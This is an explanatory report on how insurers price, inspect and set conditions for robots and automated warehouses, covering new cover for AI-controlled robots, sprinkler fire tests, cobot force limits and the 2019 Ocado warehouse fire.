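NCCI has long said that robots helped reduce claim frequency, the number of claims relative to a measure of exposure such as payroll. In its review of claims up to 2006, summarised by Insurance Journal, NCCI listed "increased use of robotics" among eight factors it believed were behind the decline. The others included better training, ergonomic design, cordless tools and anti-fraud measures. A later NCCI report, described by PropertyCasualty360, again named automation and robotics as contributing factors.

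The idea is plausible because robots take over heavy, repetitive and dangerous tasks. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study that linked exposure to robots with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. They also cite research from developing countries, which found that injury rates rose in the first years after robots arrived and fell later.

NCCI's own figures are only weak evidence that robots reduced claims. Claim frequency fell in every major industry group and in almost every occupation, including many with few robots. In the later report, the biggest fall was in office and clerical work, where industrial robots could not have had much direct effect. Robots may well have prevented injuries in factories, but neither report separates their contribution from other causes, so an insurer could not use either report to calculate a discount for buying a robot.

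That gap does little harm for a conventional factory, because any effect robots have on injuries eventually appears in the claims of the factory and its class.

### New prices for AI-controlled robots

In 2025 and 2026, insurers began to sell cover for robots that use AI to decide how to move. These robots work in warehouses, shops and public places as well as factories, and for many of them insurers have no established class of business on which to base a price.

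Tokio Marine & Nichido, Japan's largest property and casualty insurer, based the price of its policy for AI robots on that of conventional industrial cover. The policy pays for repairs, injuries and damage to third parties, and either the wages of replacement workers or the rent of a substitute robot. Premiums are about 20% above those for conventional cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). The policy was on sale by late November 2026, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*. The extra 20% looks more like a judgement about uncertainty than a figure drawn from AI robot claims, because there can hardly be many of those yet.

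Three big Chinese insurers, CPIC, Ping An and PICC, have launched robot cover since September 2025. CPIC introduced what it called the country's first policy for the commercial use of humanoid robots in October 2025, (Re)in Asia (2025) reported. *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* (An, 2025) reports that PICC's package pays for damage to the robot and harm to others, and includes natural disasters, accidents and cybersecurity incidents. *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, 2025) adds that PICC covers system crashes caused by faulty algorithms, a first for robot insurance in China.

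Demand for insurance comes partly from robot makers' customers. The founder of Deyi Robotics told An that buyers in Europe, Australia and elsewhere insist on insurance before they will use its robots. Insurers are therefore setting prices with little loss data. The accidents An reports are still anecdotes. One company's robot broke its leg while dancing, and another bumped into someone while walking.

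CPIC sells its humanoid cover by the day, week or month, PYMNTS reported in October 2026. This suits a company that rents a robot for a trade fair and has no robot payroll or factory to base a premium on. But a day is a crude exposure base, because a robot that waves at visitors for eight hours poses less risk than one that carries boxes past them. Car insurers can measure use more closely. Lemonade, according to the same article, charges Tesla drivers about half as much per mile while the car's Full Self-Driving system is on. To price robots this way, insurers would need records of what each robot did as well as how long they insured it.

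Shared policy wording could help insurers build those records, because claims are easier to combine when several insurers define a robot accident in the same way. In November 2026, (Re)in Asia's *Humanoid Robots* page reported that a Chinese insurance body would introduce model clauses for humanoid cover. Household robots may need separate figures, since a living room with children in it is very different from a fenced cell. *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux announced in October 2026 what they described as Britain's first household policy for humanoid robots.

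PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* describes a US programme from Axis Insurance for companies that make and deploy autonomous robots. The programme covers injuries and damage when a robot's AI misjudges its surroundings or its route, and physical damage when an attacker takes over the controls. It also covers lost production if a software update or sensor failure takes a robot offline without breaking anything. Under the standard equipment breakdown form, the car-parts factory would have had to bear that loss itself.

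An insurer needs to know what caused such claims before it can learn from them. Yoav Levy told Hinton (2026), in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, that a hacked robot, a robot with faulty software and a badly configured one can all knock over the same stack of boxes. Which company is responsible and which policy pays may depend on the cause. Levy runs Upstream, which sells monitoring for connected vehicles and is expanding into robots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Upstream uses data that machines already send to build a profile of each one's normal behaviour. Its backers include the insurers MSI and Nationwide. Such records could help settle claims and provide the data on hours and tasks that the Ohio study lacked.

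More data will not fully solve the pricing problem if the robot keeps changing. PYMNTS points out that the same robot can carry different risks in two warehouses, and that its software and operating limits can change after the insurer writes the policy. An update could make every robot in a fleet safer or more dangerous at once, but the premium would stay the same until renewal.

Experience rating reacts even more slowly. The experience modifier for a workers' compensation policy that starts in January 2026 is usually based on claims from policies that began in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Those claims are still good evidence about a welding arm that has run the same program since 2022, but a warehouse robot that has received a new AI model every few months no longer runs any of the versions that were in use then.

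## What do insurers inspect and require before they cover automation?

Before insurers cover an automated factory or warehouse, risk engineers assess how it could burn, break down or injure someone, and what would limit the damage. Their findings matter most for rare losses, because past claims provide little information about them.

Suppose a robot warehouse and its stock are worth $80 million, and the chance of a serious fire is 0.2% a year (the figures are invented). If a fire would destroy everything, the expected loss is $160,000 a year. Now suppose fire tests show that a certain sprinkler design holds the damage to $2 million, but that sprinklers fail in one fire out of 20:

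0.002 × (0.95 × $2 million + 0.05 × $80 million) = $11,800 a year.

The $2 million damage figure comes from the tests, and the one-in-20 failure rate depends on things an inspector can check, such as whether someone has left a valve shut. Halving the failure rate would save about twice as much as halving the damage, so an insurer needs inspections as well as tests.

### A risk engineer's visit

At the car-parts factory, the property insurer's engineer would look for causes of fire and breakdown. OSHA's guide for its inspectors lists arcing in power supplies and cords, leaks of flammable hydraulic fluid, and grippers that fail and throw parts. Engineers at the insurer Chubb use thermography, a kind of infrared imaging, which can reveal overheating connections, and they analyse oil and vibration for signs of wear. The engineer who inspected a site will often also investigate after a loss, and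 can then find out what the inspection missed.

A workers' compensation insurer would take more interest in the gate and in what happens when a technician clears a fault. OSHA warns that even a robot that can lift only 3 kilograms may do very dangerous work. Some programmed movements happen so rarely that they surprise people, and a new part or a rearranged cell can change how the robot moves. The engineer should therefore ask what has changed since the last visit.

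The Nordic insurer If publishes advice for warehouses in a 2025 information sheet, *Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)*. The company asks customers to involve its risk engineers while they are still designing the system, and says most existing sprinklers will need an upgrade. Robots shouldn't charge above anything that burns, and staff should stop using any robot or charger with a worn charging port. Customers should also have an electrical survey every year and keep fans and stereos at least two metres from the storage.

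Some of the advice from the insurer If concerns the local fire brigade. The insurer wants to know whether the brigade has enough staff and training, and whether firefighters would enter a burning building with nobody left inside to rescue. The answers affect the size of the loss, because sprinklers alone will probably not put the fire out.

### From recommendation to renewal

After a visit, the engineer normally sends the policyholder a list of recommendations, and the underwriter decides how much they matter. The insurer can make cover conditional on completing a recommendation by a deadline, or it can charge more, raise the deductible, lower the limit or refuse to renew. Insurers rarely publish how they choose. In the earlier property example, poor sprinklers cost the factory an extra $40,000 a year in premium, so a $120,000 upgrade would pay for itself in three years.

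The property insurer FM, formerly called FM Global, announced that its clients completed more than 48,000 loss prevention recommendations in 2025 (FM, 2026). It estimated that this work reduced their exposure to loss by $1 trillion, a figure that refers to property at risk rather than losses avoided.

FM is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and in the same announcement it promised them a credit of about $1.5 billion after a year of unusually low losses. The credit is a weak incentive to carry out any one recommendation. Under the 2025/2026 plan, FM gave 5% to policyholders of fewer than five consecutive years and 10% to those in the next tier, so the rate depended on how long a client had stayed. The client's own premium and terms are a more direct incentive.

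### Inspections that the law requires

A factory can refuse most of an insurer's recommendations and look for another insurer, but it usually can't refuse a boiler inspection. Most US states require qualified inspectors to examine boilers and many other pressure vessels at set intervals, because an exploding boiler can kill people who have nothing to do with the business. The owner needs a valid certificate to keep operating the equipment.

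The inspector often works for the company that insures the boiler. Chubb's engineers, for example, carry out "required jurisdictional inspections" as well as voluntary surveys. The same person may therefore enforce a legal rule for the boiler but only offer advice about the robots. US law requires no equivalent periodic certificate for a robot cell, although OSHA can inspect the plant and penalise an employer for unsafe conditions.

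### Why robot warehouses burn badly

FM's engineers base much of their advice on its data sheets, a free library of engineering guidelines. FM writes them using nearly 200 years of loss experience, its own research, and advice from equipment makers and standards committees. Professional Roofing's *Important FM updates* describes the sheets, which are not building codes, as "a guide and expectation" for buildings that FM insures.

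Data Sheet 8-34 covers automated storage. In some of these warehouses, machines fetch containers from tall racks separated by narrow aisles. Others, called top-loading systems, have no aisles. Plastic bins are stacked in a metal grid, and robots run along tracks on top and lift them out.

Both arrangements pack a lot of fuel into a small space and keep water away from it. Plastic containers burn much more severely than cardboard ones, according to FM Global's *Protect Your Warehouse From Emerging Fire Risks*. Those with open tops fill with sprinkler water that should run down to the fire below. The steel angles that support containers in a rack can also divert water, and flames can easily cross an aisle of 1.2 metres or less. In a top-loading grid, the robots block some of the spray.

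The main US sprinkler standard, NFPA 13, offered little help with these systems. FM Global studied them for five years and spent millions of dollars on large fire tests, computer simulations and more than 200 water-flow tests. It then completely rewrote the data sheet in 2017 (Sanchez de Muniain, *Warehouse robots*, 2017).

The new approach for racks was to stop a fire close to where it starts. A typical double rack of solid plastic containers needs three rows of sprinklers inside it for roughly every three metres of height. FM Global no longer recommended plywood or metal barriers between tiers. Owners could also save money by choosing containers that drain near the bottom, which allow more height between rows of sprinklers.

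### The fire tests

A top-loading grid has no room for sprinklers among the bins, so the water has to come from the ceiling. Testers have tried to find out how much water is needed.

Preston's *AutoStore Compact Storage System* describes an early series of fire tests at Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Illinois. Researchers built a grid of 1,120 bins, filled them with cartons of polystyrene cups, and placed a robot on top to obstruct the sprinkler spray. They lit a fuel-soaked block at floor level, ran the sprinklers for 30 minutes, and then sent in firefighters. The sprinklers kept the damage within the agreed area in three of the four tests.

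*Top-Load Automated Storage Retrieval Systems (ASRS)* (Plummer, 2020) describes an FM Global test that used more water on a smaller grid under a 12-metre ceiling. After half an hour the fire looked to be under control, and the team turned the sprinklers off to see if it was out. When smoke appeared, they turned the water back on and finished putting out the fire with monitor nozzles, which are fixed water cannons.

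AutoStore, a maker of top-loading systems, returned to UL in 2022 with FM Global's support and tried to put the fire out with sprinklers alone. The grid held 860 bins and three dummy robots. In the first test, two sprinklers ran for two hours at 4.5 bar, but the fire spread too far and firefighters had to extinguish it. The testers then raised the pressure to 8.3 bar. The next three fires went out without firefighters, and no more than three sprinklers opened in any of them. Haraldseid (2024) reported these results for AutoStore in *Fire Protection, research and testing*.

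| Tests | Water per minute (litres per square metre) | Ceiling height | Who put the fire out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early UL series, described by Preston | 24.5 to 30 | 8.3 to 10.7 m | Firefighters, after 30 minutes of sprinklers |
| FM Global, described by Plummer | 49 | 12 m | Operators with monitor nozzles and sprinklers |
| UL 2022, first test | 81.5 | 9.1 m | Firefighters, after two hours of sprinklers |
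| UL 2022, other three tests | 114.1 | 9.1 m | Sprinklers alone |

The series also differed in their bins and sprinklers, so the table does not show an exact threshold. The 2022 tests are the best evidence because the testers changed the pressure and kept nearly everything else the same, though they ran few trials at each setting. AutoStore had a commercial interest in the tests succeeding, but FM Global, which had a commercial interest in avoiding fire claims, added the design to the data sheet in July 2023.

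Size is a bigger limitation, because the 2022 grid covered only about 16 square metres. *Top–Loading ASRS Pre-incident Planning* (2024), a guide for fire services, includes a sample plan for a grid about 650 times as large, with 65 robots weighing about 300 pounds each. The small test is relevant only if the sprinklers stop the fire before it spreads far. If they don't, firefighters have to pull the grid apart while watching for robots overhead and bins full of water.

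### What Data Sheet 8-34 asks for

Plummer's presentation came a year after a robot's charging fault started a fire that destroyed the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Andover, England. For top-loading systems, the guidance then included:

- enough water for sprinklers, nozzles and hoses to run for two hours, or four if the ceiling is higher than 7.6 metres
- vertical barriers that divide the storage into sections of no more than 93 square metres
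- at least two remote-controlled monitor nozzles with infrared cameras, if the ceiling is higher than 7.6 metres and there are no barriers
- early detection that stops robots from charging and sends them to a holding area
- walkways to the top of the grid, with at least two ways out
- a written and tested plan for the fire service.

Owners can also reduce the hazard by buying bins that do not spread flames to neighbouring bins, even with no sprinklers or firefighters. FM Approvals' *New Standard* (2024) introduced a certification test for such bins in January 2024.

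FM relaxed its rules for small storage systems in April or May 2026, according to Pio's *Reducing fire upgrade cost for the P-range*. Pio sells small top-loading systems and worked with FM on the change, so it had an interest in lighter rules. The relaxed rules cover storage up to 6.1 metres high on no more than 185 square metres of floor, or up to 2.4 metres high on no more than 930 square metres. If the sprinklers meet FM's design, these systems no longer need barriers, monitor nozzles or high walkways, and a two-hour water supply is enough. Firefighters must still be able to finish putting out a fire.

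Pio estimated the fire upgrades for one customer's 2024 installation at $126,500, nearly 30% of Pio's upfront fee. The new rules would have cut that by $90,000. Small customers had been paying for precautions designed for much larger warehouses because the insurer wrote one rule for everyone and took years to refine it.

The data sheet's influence extends beyond FM's own clients. *Automatic storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2024), published by the public fire service Fire and Rescue NSW, recommends that people who design or assess buildings with these systems in New South Wales consider the data sheet's provisions.

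### How hard can a robot press before it hurts?

Fencing resolves most safety questions about a conventional robot arm, but a cobot may touch people during normal work. Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is the DGUV, paid for research into how hard a touch is acceptable. These insurers cover injuries at work and have a legal duty to help prevent them.

From 2011 to 2014, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people at 29 points on the body, three times at each point. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes the method. The researchers held the body part still and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it, increasing the force almost steadily. Each volunteer pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. Instruments recorded the total force and how it spread across the skin.

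The standards committee used these results in ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. The pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds (Zimmermann, 2024, *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*). Taken literally, this means that about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. Choosing that percentile required a judgement about how much discomfort is tolerable, which an experiment could not have settled.

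Other limits in the specification were provisional. The Mainz study measured slow pressing by a small, fairly hard object, which resembles a robot arm pinning a hand against a table. It did not measure sudden blows or contact with broad, soft surfaces. For these, the committee relied on published injury data and estimated conversion factors.

Between 2015 and 2019, the accident insurers funded further work with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation. Researchers swung a padded or hard-tipped pendulum at volunteers, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain. Doctors ruled out blows to the neck muscle as too dangerous. Among the 112 people tested, men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body. DGUV submitted the results to the standards committees. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, Part 2 of ISO 10218,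 the main robot safety standard, is now meant to contain verified limits.

### Measuring a cobot

To check a cobot, the integrator first works out where the arm could hit or trap someone during the task, and which part of the body it would reach. The integrator then puts a measuring device in that spot. One such device, the KDMG-KOLROBOT, was built by DGUV's research institute and has mechanical properties resembling those of the human body. The robot runs into the device at working speed, and the integrator compares the measured force and pressure with the limits for that body part. ISO/PAS 5672, a newer specification, sets out test methods.

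Simple physics shows which changes help. If the body behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, and an arm with effective mass *m* hits it at speed *v*, all the energy of motion goes into compressing the spring:

½*mv*² = *F*² ÷ 2*k*, so the peak force *F* = *v* × √(*mk*).

With an effective mass of 4 kilograms, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and a speed of 0.5 metres per second (invented figures), the peak force is 200 newtons. At half the speed, it is 100 newtons. Real tissue is more complicated than the spring this calculation assumes, but the result is a fair first estimate.

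The shape of the tool matters as well, because pressure is force divided by area. A force of 100 newtons produces four times as much pressure through a one-square-centimetre edge as through a four-square-centimetre pad. An integrator whose robot fails the test can pad it, round its edges or slow it down, though slowing it down usually means making fewer parts per hour.

Passing the test doesn't make the job entirely safe, because force limits don't prevent the falls and strains found in the Ohio claims.

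### The robot safety standards

R15.06 is the American version of ISO 10218, with an added part for employers. Under these standards, the integrator must assess the risks of the whole installation, including the ways people can be expected to misuse it, which was at issue in the Holbrook case.

The integrator must then remove hazards through design where possible, guard against those it can't remove, and warn users about any remaining risk. Safety controls must also be reliable. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 usually required that a single fault not disable a safety function, such as the stop triggered by opening a gate.

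The committee revised ISO 10218 in 2025, and the new R15.06 followed later that year. Besides adding cyber threats to the risks that companies must consider, the revision:

- states the reliability required of individual safety functions more explicitly
- divides robots into two classes according to their potential to cause harm
- incorporates the rules for collaborative applications that had been in ISO/TS 15066.

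Insurers can use the standards as a list of evidence to request: the risk assessment, the test results for the safety functions and, for a cobot, the force and pressure measurements. After an accident, a liability insurer can use the same documents to defend the integrator, or may discover from them that the integrator skipped a step. But documents from the day of installation can't show that the gate switch still works, so a workers' compensation insurer also has reason to visit.

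### Why these tests are useful to insurers

Fire and force behave much the same way each time. In the early UL series, the first sprinkler opened after 15 minutes 23 seconds in one full grid and after 16 minutes 3 seconds in another under the same ceiling. Under a lower ceiling, it opened after about nine minutes in a full grid. A partly empty grid took about seven minutes because more air reached the flames. An insurer can apply such results to a warehouse that has never had a fire if it resembles the one in the test.

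An installed system has to keep resembling the one that was tested. Rago and Kaplan, of the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, note that Data Sheet 8-34 gives sprinkler designs only for the compact systems that FM has tested. If the owner starts to store aerosols or replaces the bins, the old test results may no longer apply. Likewise, a cobot with a new gripper needs new measurements. A risk engineer can see these changes on a visit.

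Testers also need to agree in advance on what counts as harm. In the second early UL test, a pipe blocked some of the spray, and the fire spread sideways beyond the permitted damage area. The testers counted the test as a failure on that criterion, although it did very well on two other measures. Only one sprinkler opened, and the steel at the ceiling reached 39°C, against a limit of 540°C. The testers lowered the ceiling and increased the water for the next two tests.

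## Do insurers' conditions reduce accidents?

Insurers' inspections and conditions probably prevent some accidents, but the evidence is better for common workplace injuries than for rare disasters such as warehouse fires. A fire test can prove that a sprinkler design works, but it can't show whether insuring businesses reduces the number of fires they have. Legal scholars disagree about whether it does.

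### The case for insurers as regulators

In the article *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments or courts can. Once a firm has paid its premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing a claim. Competition strengthens that incentive, because an insurer that finds a cheap way to cut losses can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals.

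Insurers also know things their customers don't. A factory may have one serious accident in 20 years, while its insurer handles claims from thousands of factories and shares data with other insurers through rating bureaus. Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of the article, notes that even a commercial buyer may not realise how much a simple precaution would save until an insurer puts a price on it. Government agencies collect data too, but they don't pay for the harm caused by a bad rule, whereas an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk.

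A regulator usually requires a precaution of everyone, whereas an insurer can offer a discount and let each firm decide. Suppose an extra light curtain would reduce expected claims by $10,000 a year at each of two factories, and the insurer offers $8,000 off the annual premium. The newer factory can install and run the curtain for $5,000 a year, so it accepts. The older one declines because it would have to rebuild the cell, bringing its cost to $15,000 a year. A law requiring the curtain at both factories would make the older one spend $15,000 a year to prevent $10,000 in claims.

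The discount leads factories to the right decision only if claims include all the harm. Workers' compensation generally doesn't pay for pain and suffering. If the curtain would also prevent $8,000 a year of suffering, the old factory ought to install it, but the insurer has no financial reason to offer a larger discount. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe the same weakness in car insurance. An insurer that covers only the driver's own injuries has little reason to discourage heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside and do more damage to everyone else.

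Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly benefit other people. LoJack, a transmitter hidden in a car, helps the police find the car after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it deters them from stealing any car, but the owner who buys it pays the full price. Insurers often gave these owners a 20% discount because they also covered many of the other cars. Safety research works in a similar way. No single warehouse owner would have paid for the fire tests behind Data Sheet 8-34, but an insurer of many warehouses could recover the cost.

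### The case against

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) traces the opposing case to two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They accept that insurers try to prevent losses but argue that most of these efforts only limit the carelessness that insurance itself encourages.

Suppose a group of uninsured factories has ten accidents a year. They buy insurance and take less care, and the number rises to 14. The insurer then sends inspectors, and the number falls to 12. The insurer can truthfully report that its inspectors prevented two accidents, but the factories still have two more than before they bought insurance. FM's count of 48,000 completed recommendations can't show whether insurance reduces accidents overall, because nobody knows what FM's clients would have done without it.

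Competition can also weaken an insurer's conditions. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe an insurer that wins customers by finding cheap precautions, but a rival can win the same customers by requiring none. The customer saves money and trouble immediately, and if losses are rare, the rival may not discover its mistake for years. According to Trout, critics have found insurers that charged too little to gain market share, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

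Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, thinks insurance can still make people safer. This can happen when a firm had too little reason to be careful before it was insured. Suppose an integrator has $1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $5 million of harm, which a $20,000 precaution would prevent. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, so the precaution is worth buying. But the integrator can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year and it saves money by skipping the precaution. An insurer that sells it $5 million of liability cover takes on the full $50,000 and has good reason to insist on the precaution.

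Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because it can't pay what a court would order. Trout lists other reasons that firms take too little care, including overconfident managers and the hope of a government bailout. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers. Customers already punish a company for selling faulty products, but they may never hear about a risk to its neighbours.

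Both sides have mostly argued from examples, as Trout admits he did in his earlier work. Comparing similar firms that faced different insurers' conditions would give better evidence. This is easier to do for workplace injuries because there are so many of them.

### Fewer injuries or fewer claims?

Experience rating gives employers a financial reason to prevent injuries. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that it has improved safety, especially at larger firms. This makes sense because a large firm's premium depends more on its own claims than a small firm's does.

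Employers also gain by keeping injuries out of the claims record. Suppose a worker at the car-parts factory has an injury that costs $15,000, which is below the split point. Under the formula and invented figures used earlier, the claim would raise the factory's mod by about 0.09 and its premium by about $9,200 a year, or $27,600 over three years. The factory could pay the worker $15,000 privately and still save $12,600, or it could save the full $27,600 by pressuring the worker not to report the injury. Either way, the claims record would make the factory look safer than it is.

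Experience rating seems to lead employers to put more effort into both safety and managing claims. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon reported this in 2002 after surveying firms in Quebec. Some claims management is useful, such as finding lighter work for someone with a bad back, but some discourages people with genuine injuries from claiming.

Deaths are much harder to hide than minor injuries, so a fall in death rates is stronger evidence of real prevention than a fall in minor claims. Ontario introduced experience rating in forestry and construction in 1984, and in 1993 Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins found that it had reduced death rates in both industries. Their finding covers two dangerous industries in one province, however. In a 2007 review, Emile Tompa and colleagues called the evidence that experience rating reduces injuries "moderate".

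### Do inspections work?

The effect of insurers' visits is hard to measure because insurers don't choose sites at random. They tend to send engineers to large sites, dangerous sites and sites that have just had a bad year. If a factory had six injuries last year and that was unusually high, it will probably have fewer this year whether or not anyone visits. A comparison of claims before and after a visit would wrongly attribute that drop to the visit.

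A study of government inspections in California avoided this problem because the state safety regulator had chosen some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In 2012, they reported that inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. They found no evidence that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

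The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so employers might have suppressed claims here too. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so suppression would have reduced the number of claims more than their cost. Instead, the cost fell more than the number, which suggests that inspections prevented real injuries, including some serious ones.

An insurer could afford many visits if they worked as well as these state inspections. The car-parts factory has expected losses of $40,000 a year, so a 26% reduction would save $10,400 a year. But the comparison isn't exact, because a state inspector can fine an employer, while an insurer's engineer can only report to an underwriter, who may not want to lose the customer. Fines probably matter, because Tompa's review found stronger evidence for penalties that employers had actually received than for inspections in general.

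Insurers can also reduce harm by sharing what they learn from claims. In the Closed Claims Project, anaesthetists in the United States studied malpractice insurers' files on finished cases to find out how patients had come to harm. Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that helped sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get. Monitoring equipment improved in the same period, so the project can't account for the whole decline. Still, pooling files helps when losses are rare. A hospital might see one such death in a decade, but the pooled files contained enough of them to reveal patterns.

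### The fire at Ocado's warehouse

Robot warehouses have had few serious fires whose data could be pooled, so individual cases matter more as evidence. The best-documented case is the 2019 fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover. FM Global insured the building and had designed its sprinkler system, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019).

The warehouse opened in 2016 in a converted high-bay building. Its top-loading system had more than 500 robots on two grids, one chilled and one at room temperature. Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, with no room for people inside. The building had no openings high up to let smoke out. An air-sampling system was supposed to detect a fire early, and the sprinklers to hold it until firefighters arrived.

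The trade publication IFSEC Global reported that FM Global gave the site a Highly Protected Risk award in 2018 for its extensive sprinkler system. Coresight Research (2019) mentioned media reports of a "gold safety award" for the sprinklers in June 2018, which was probably the same award. Neither FM Global nor Ocado seems to have confirmed it publicly.

Security camera footage gave investigators a precise record of how the fire began on 5 February 2019:

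- **1:41 a.m.** Electricity arced while a robot was charging at the edge of the room-temperature grid. The fault set fire to the plastic lid on top of the robot.
- **2:15 a.m.** An engineer saw the fire. The air-sampling system had missed it for 34 minutes. Staff tried to put it out themselves and did not call the fire service.
- **2:26 a.m.** The sprinklers came on. Staff later turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly.
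- **About 2:45 a.m.** Staff had turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service, roughly an hour after the fire started. An early account in Insurance Journal put the call at 2:34.

Firefighters cut holes in the roof to reach the fire. They tried water jets, foam and high-pressure lances, but none worked. At the height of the fire, more than 300 firefighters were at the site, and about 100 residents left their homes because a three-tonne ammonia cylinder might explode, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The fire lasted four days and destroyed the building.

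### What an inspector could have known

The award seems to have been for the sprinklers, which did come on. An inspector can check that a system has the right pipes, pumps and water supply, but it is much harder to check whether someone will close a valve in the middle of the night.

Closing the valve was an easy mistake to make. FM Global's own testers turned the water off too soon in the trial that Plummer described. According to IFSEC Global, the fire brigade did the same during a 1990 fire at a company headquarters in Basingstoke, also in Hampshire, shutting off the sprinklers while the roof was still burning. A judge later called the decision "a bad blunder" and held the county liable.

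Other failures at Andover were easier to find in advance:

| What went wrong | Could an inspection have found it? |
|---|---|
| A charging unit arced | Perhaps. A thermal or electrical survey can find faults, but this one may have developed between visits |
| The robot's plastic lid caught fire | Yes. The lid was in plain view and served no practical purpose |
| The detection system missed the fire | Probably, by lighting a small test fire in the worst position for the airflow |
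| Staff delayed calling the fire service | Partly. An inspector can read the emergency plan and ask for a drill |
| Staff turned off the sprinklers | Partly. An inspector can check training and whether valves are locked, but can't control what people do in a fire |

The suggested test fire is practical. A writer for IFSEC Global has specified air-sampling smoke detectors for large warehouses and required suppliers to test them on real electrical and paper fires, and a surprising number failed.

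Experts disagree about how much the five minutes mattered. BAFSA, a British sprinkler trade body, thinks one or two sprinklers would probably have kept the fire small for hours if staff had left them on. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority called the shutdown a significant factor, but its follow-up report, *Presentation* (2019), found it "difficult to envisage" how anyone could have prevented the loss. Both had an interest in their conclusions, since BAFSA promotes sprinklers and the fire authority was reviewing its own firefighters. Neither view can be tested, but BAFSA's confidence seems too high because the fire had already burned for 45 minutes in a grid full of plastic and packaging when the sprinklers came on.

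### Who paid for the fire?

The insurers accepted Ocado's claim even though its staff had turned off the sprinklers. Property insurance normally covers employees' mistakes and would be worth much less if it didn't.

Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) put the cost at £111.8 million, made up of £104.5 million for destroyed buildings, machines, software and stock, and £7.3 million for other costs such as redundancy pay and transport for staff who had to work elsewhere. By the end of its financial year on 1 December 2019, Ocado had received £74 million from its insurers. It counted only £23.8 million of this as income that year, because under accounting rules it had to wait until it had spent the money on rebuilding or incurred the business losses that the payment covered.

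Ocado Group's *Further strong progress supporting our partners* (2021) recorded another £103.9 million of insurance income for 2020, and its *Full Year Results 2021* recorded £78.6 million. The income over the three years totalled £206.3 million, almost double the original £111.8 million. In the first two years, about half of it was for business interruption, including some losses far from the fire. To replace the lost capacity, Ocado took back space that the supermarket chain Morrisons had been using at Ocado's own warehouse in Erith, near London, and claimed for the fees Morrisons no longer paid.

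An underwriter who looked only at the building's value would have badly underestimated this risk. Andover handled about 10% of Ocado's orders, and Ocado had expected it to provide the same capacity again for growth. By contrast, a traditional grocer with several hundred shops can send customers to the next town if it loses one.

Ocado still had good reasons to prevent another fire. It cut hundreds of jobs and lost sales while its rivals could keep growing. Its technology business also depended on persuading grocers in other countries that robot warehouses were safe. According to Logistics Matters' *Ocado fire*, the company removed the plastic lids, fitted more smoke detectors and planned to add heat sensors. Ocado also said it had used the first-generation charging units only at Andover.

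In 2021, three robots collided at Erith and started another fire. According to the Fire Protection Association's *Ocado Case Study*, it briefly affected only 1% of the grid's capacity. Ocado Group later reported £6.4 million of insurance income from the fire. The smaller loss is encouraging, but the two fires had different causes and started in different buildings, so the comparison can't show how much the new precautions helped. It also can't separate the effect of FM Global's advice from that of changes Ocado would have made anyway after the earlier fire destroyed a warehouse.

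### Lessons from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent in software, and its conditions have varied a good deal with the market. For much of the 2010s, the business was profitable, and insurers competed for customers with lower prices, broader cover and shorter questionnaires. From about 2019, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses. By late 2021, US prices had more than doubled in a year, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers also began to refuse customers that lacked secure backups or multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

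This evidence partly supports both sides of the academic dispute. Insurers eventually demanded better security, as Ben-Shahar and Logue would expect. But they relaxed their standards while losses were low and tightened them only after criminals exposed the problem, which is closer to what Abraham and Schwarcz describe.

Some of the precautions insurers require are associated with fewer incidents. In 2023, Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by changing unsafe default settings and switching off services they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication was much more weakly linked to fewer incidents, and it helped only where companies used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. An insurer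 will therefore learn very little by asking only whether a company has multi-factor authentication.

These figures don't prove that hardening prevented the attacks. A company that hardens its systems probably has a good security team, which will also be doing many other things well. The study also relied on companies' own reports, whereas a risk engineer can inspect a sprinkler valve in person.

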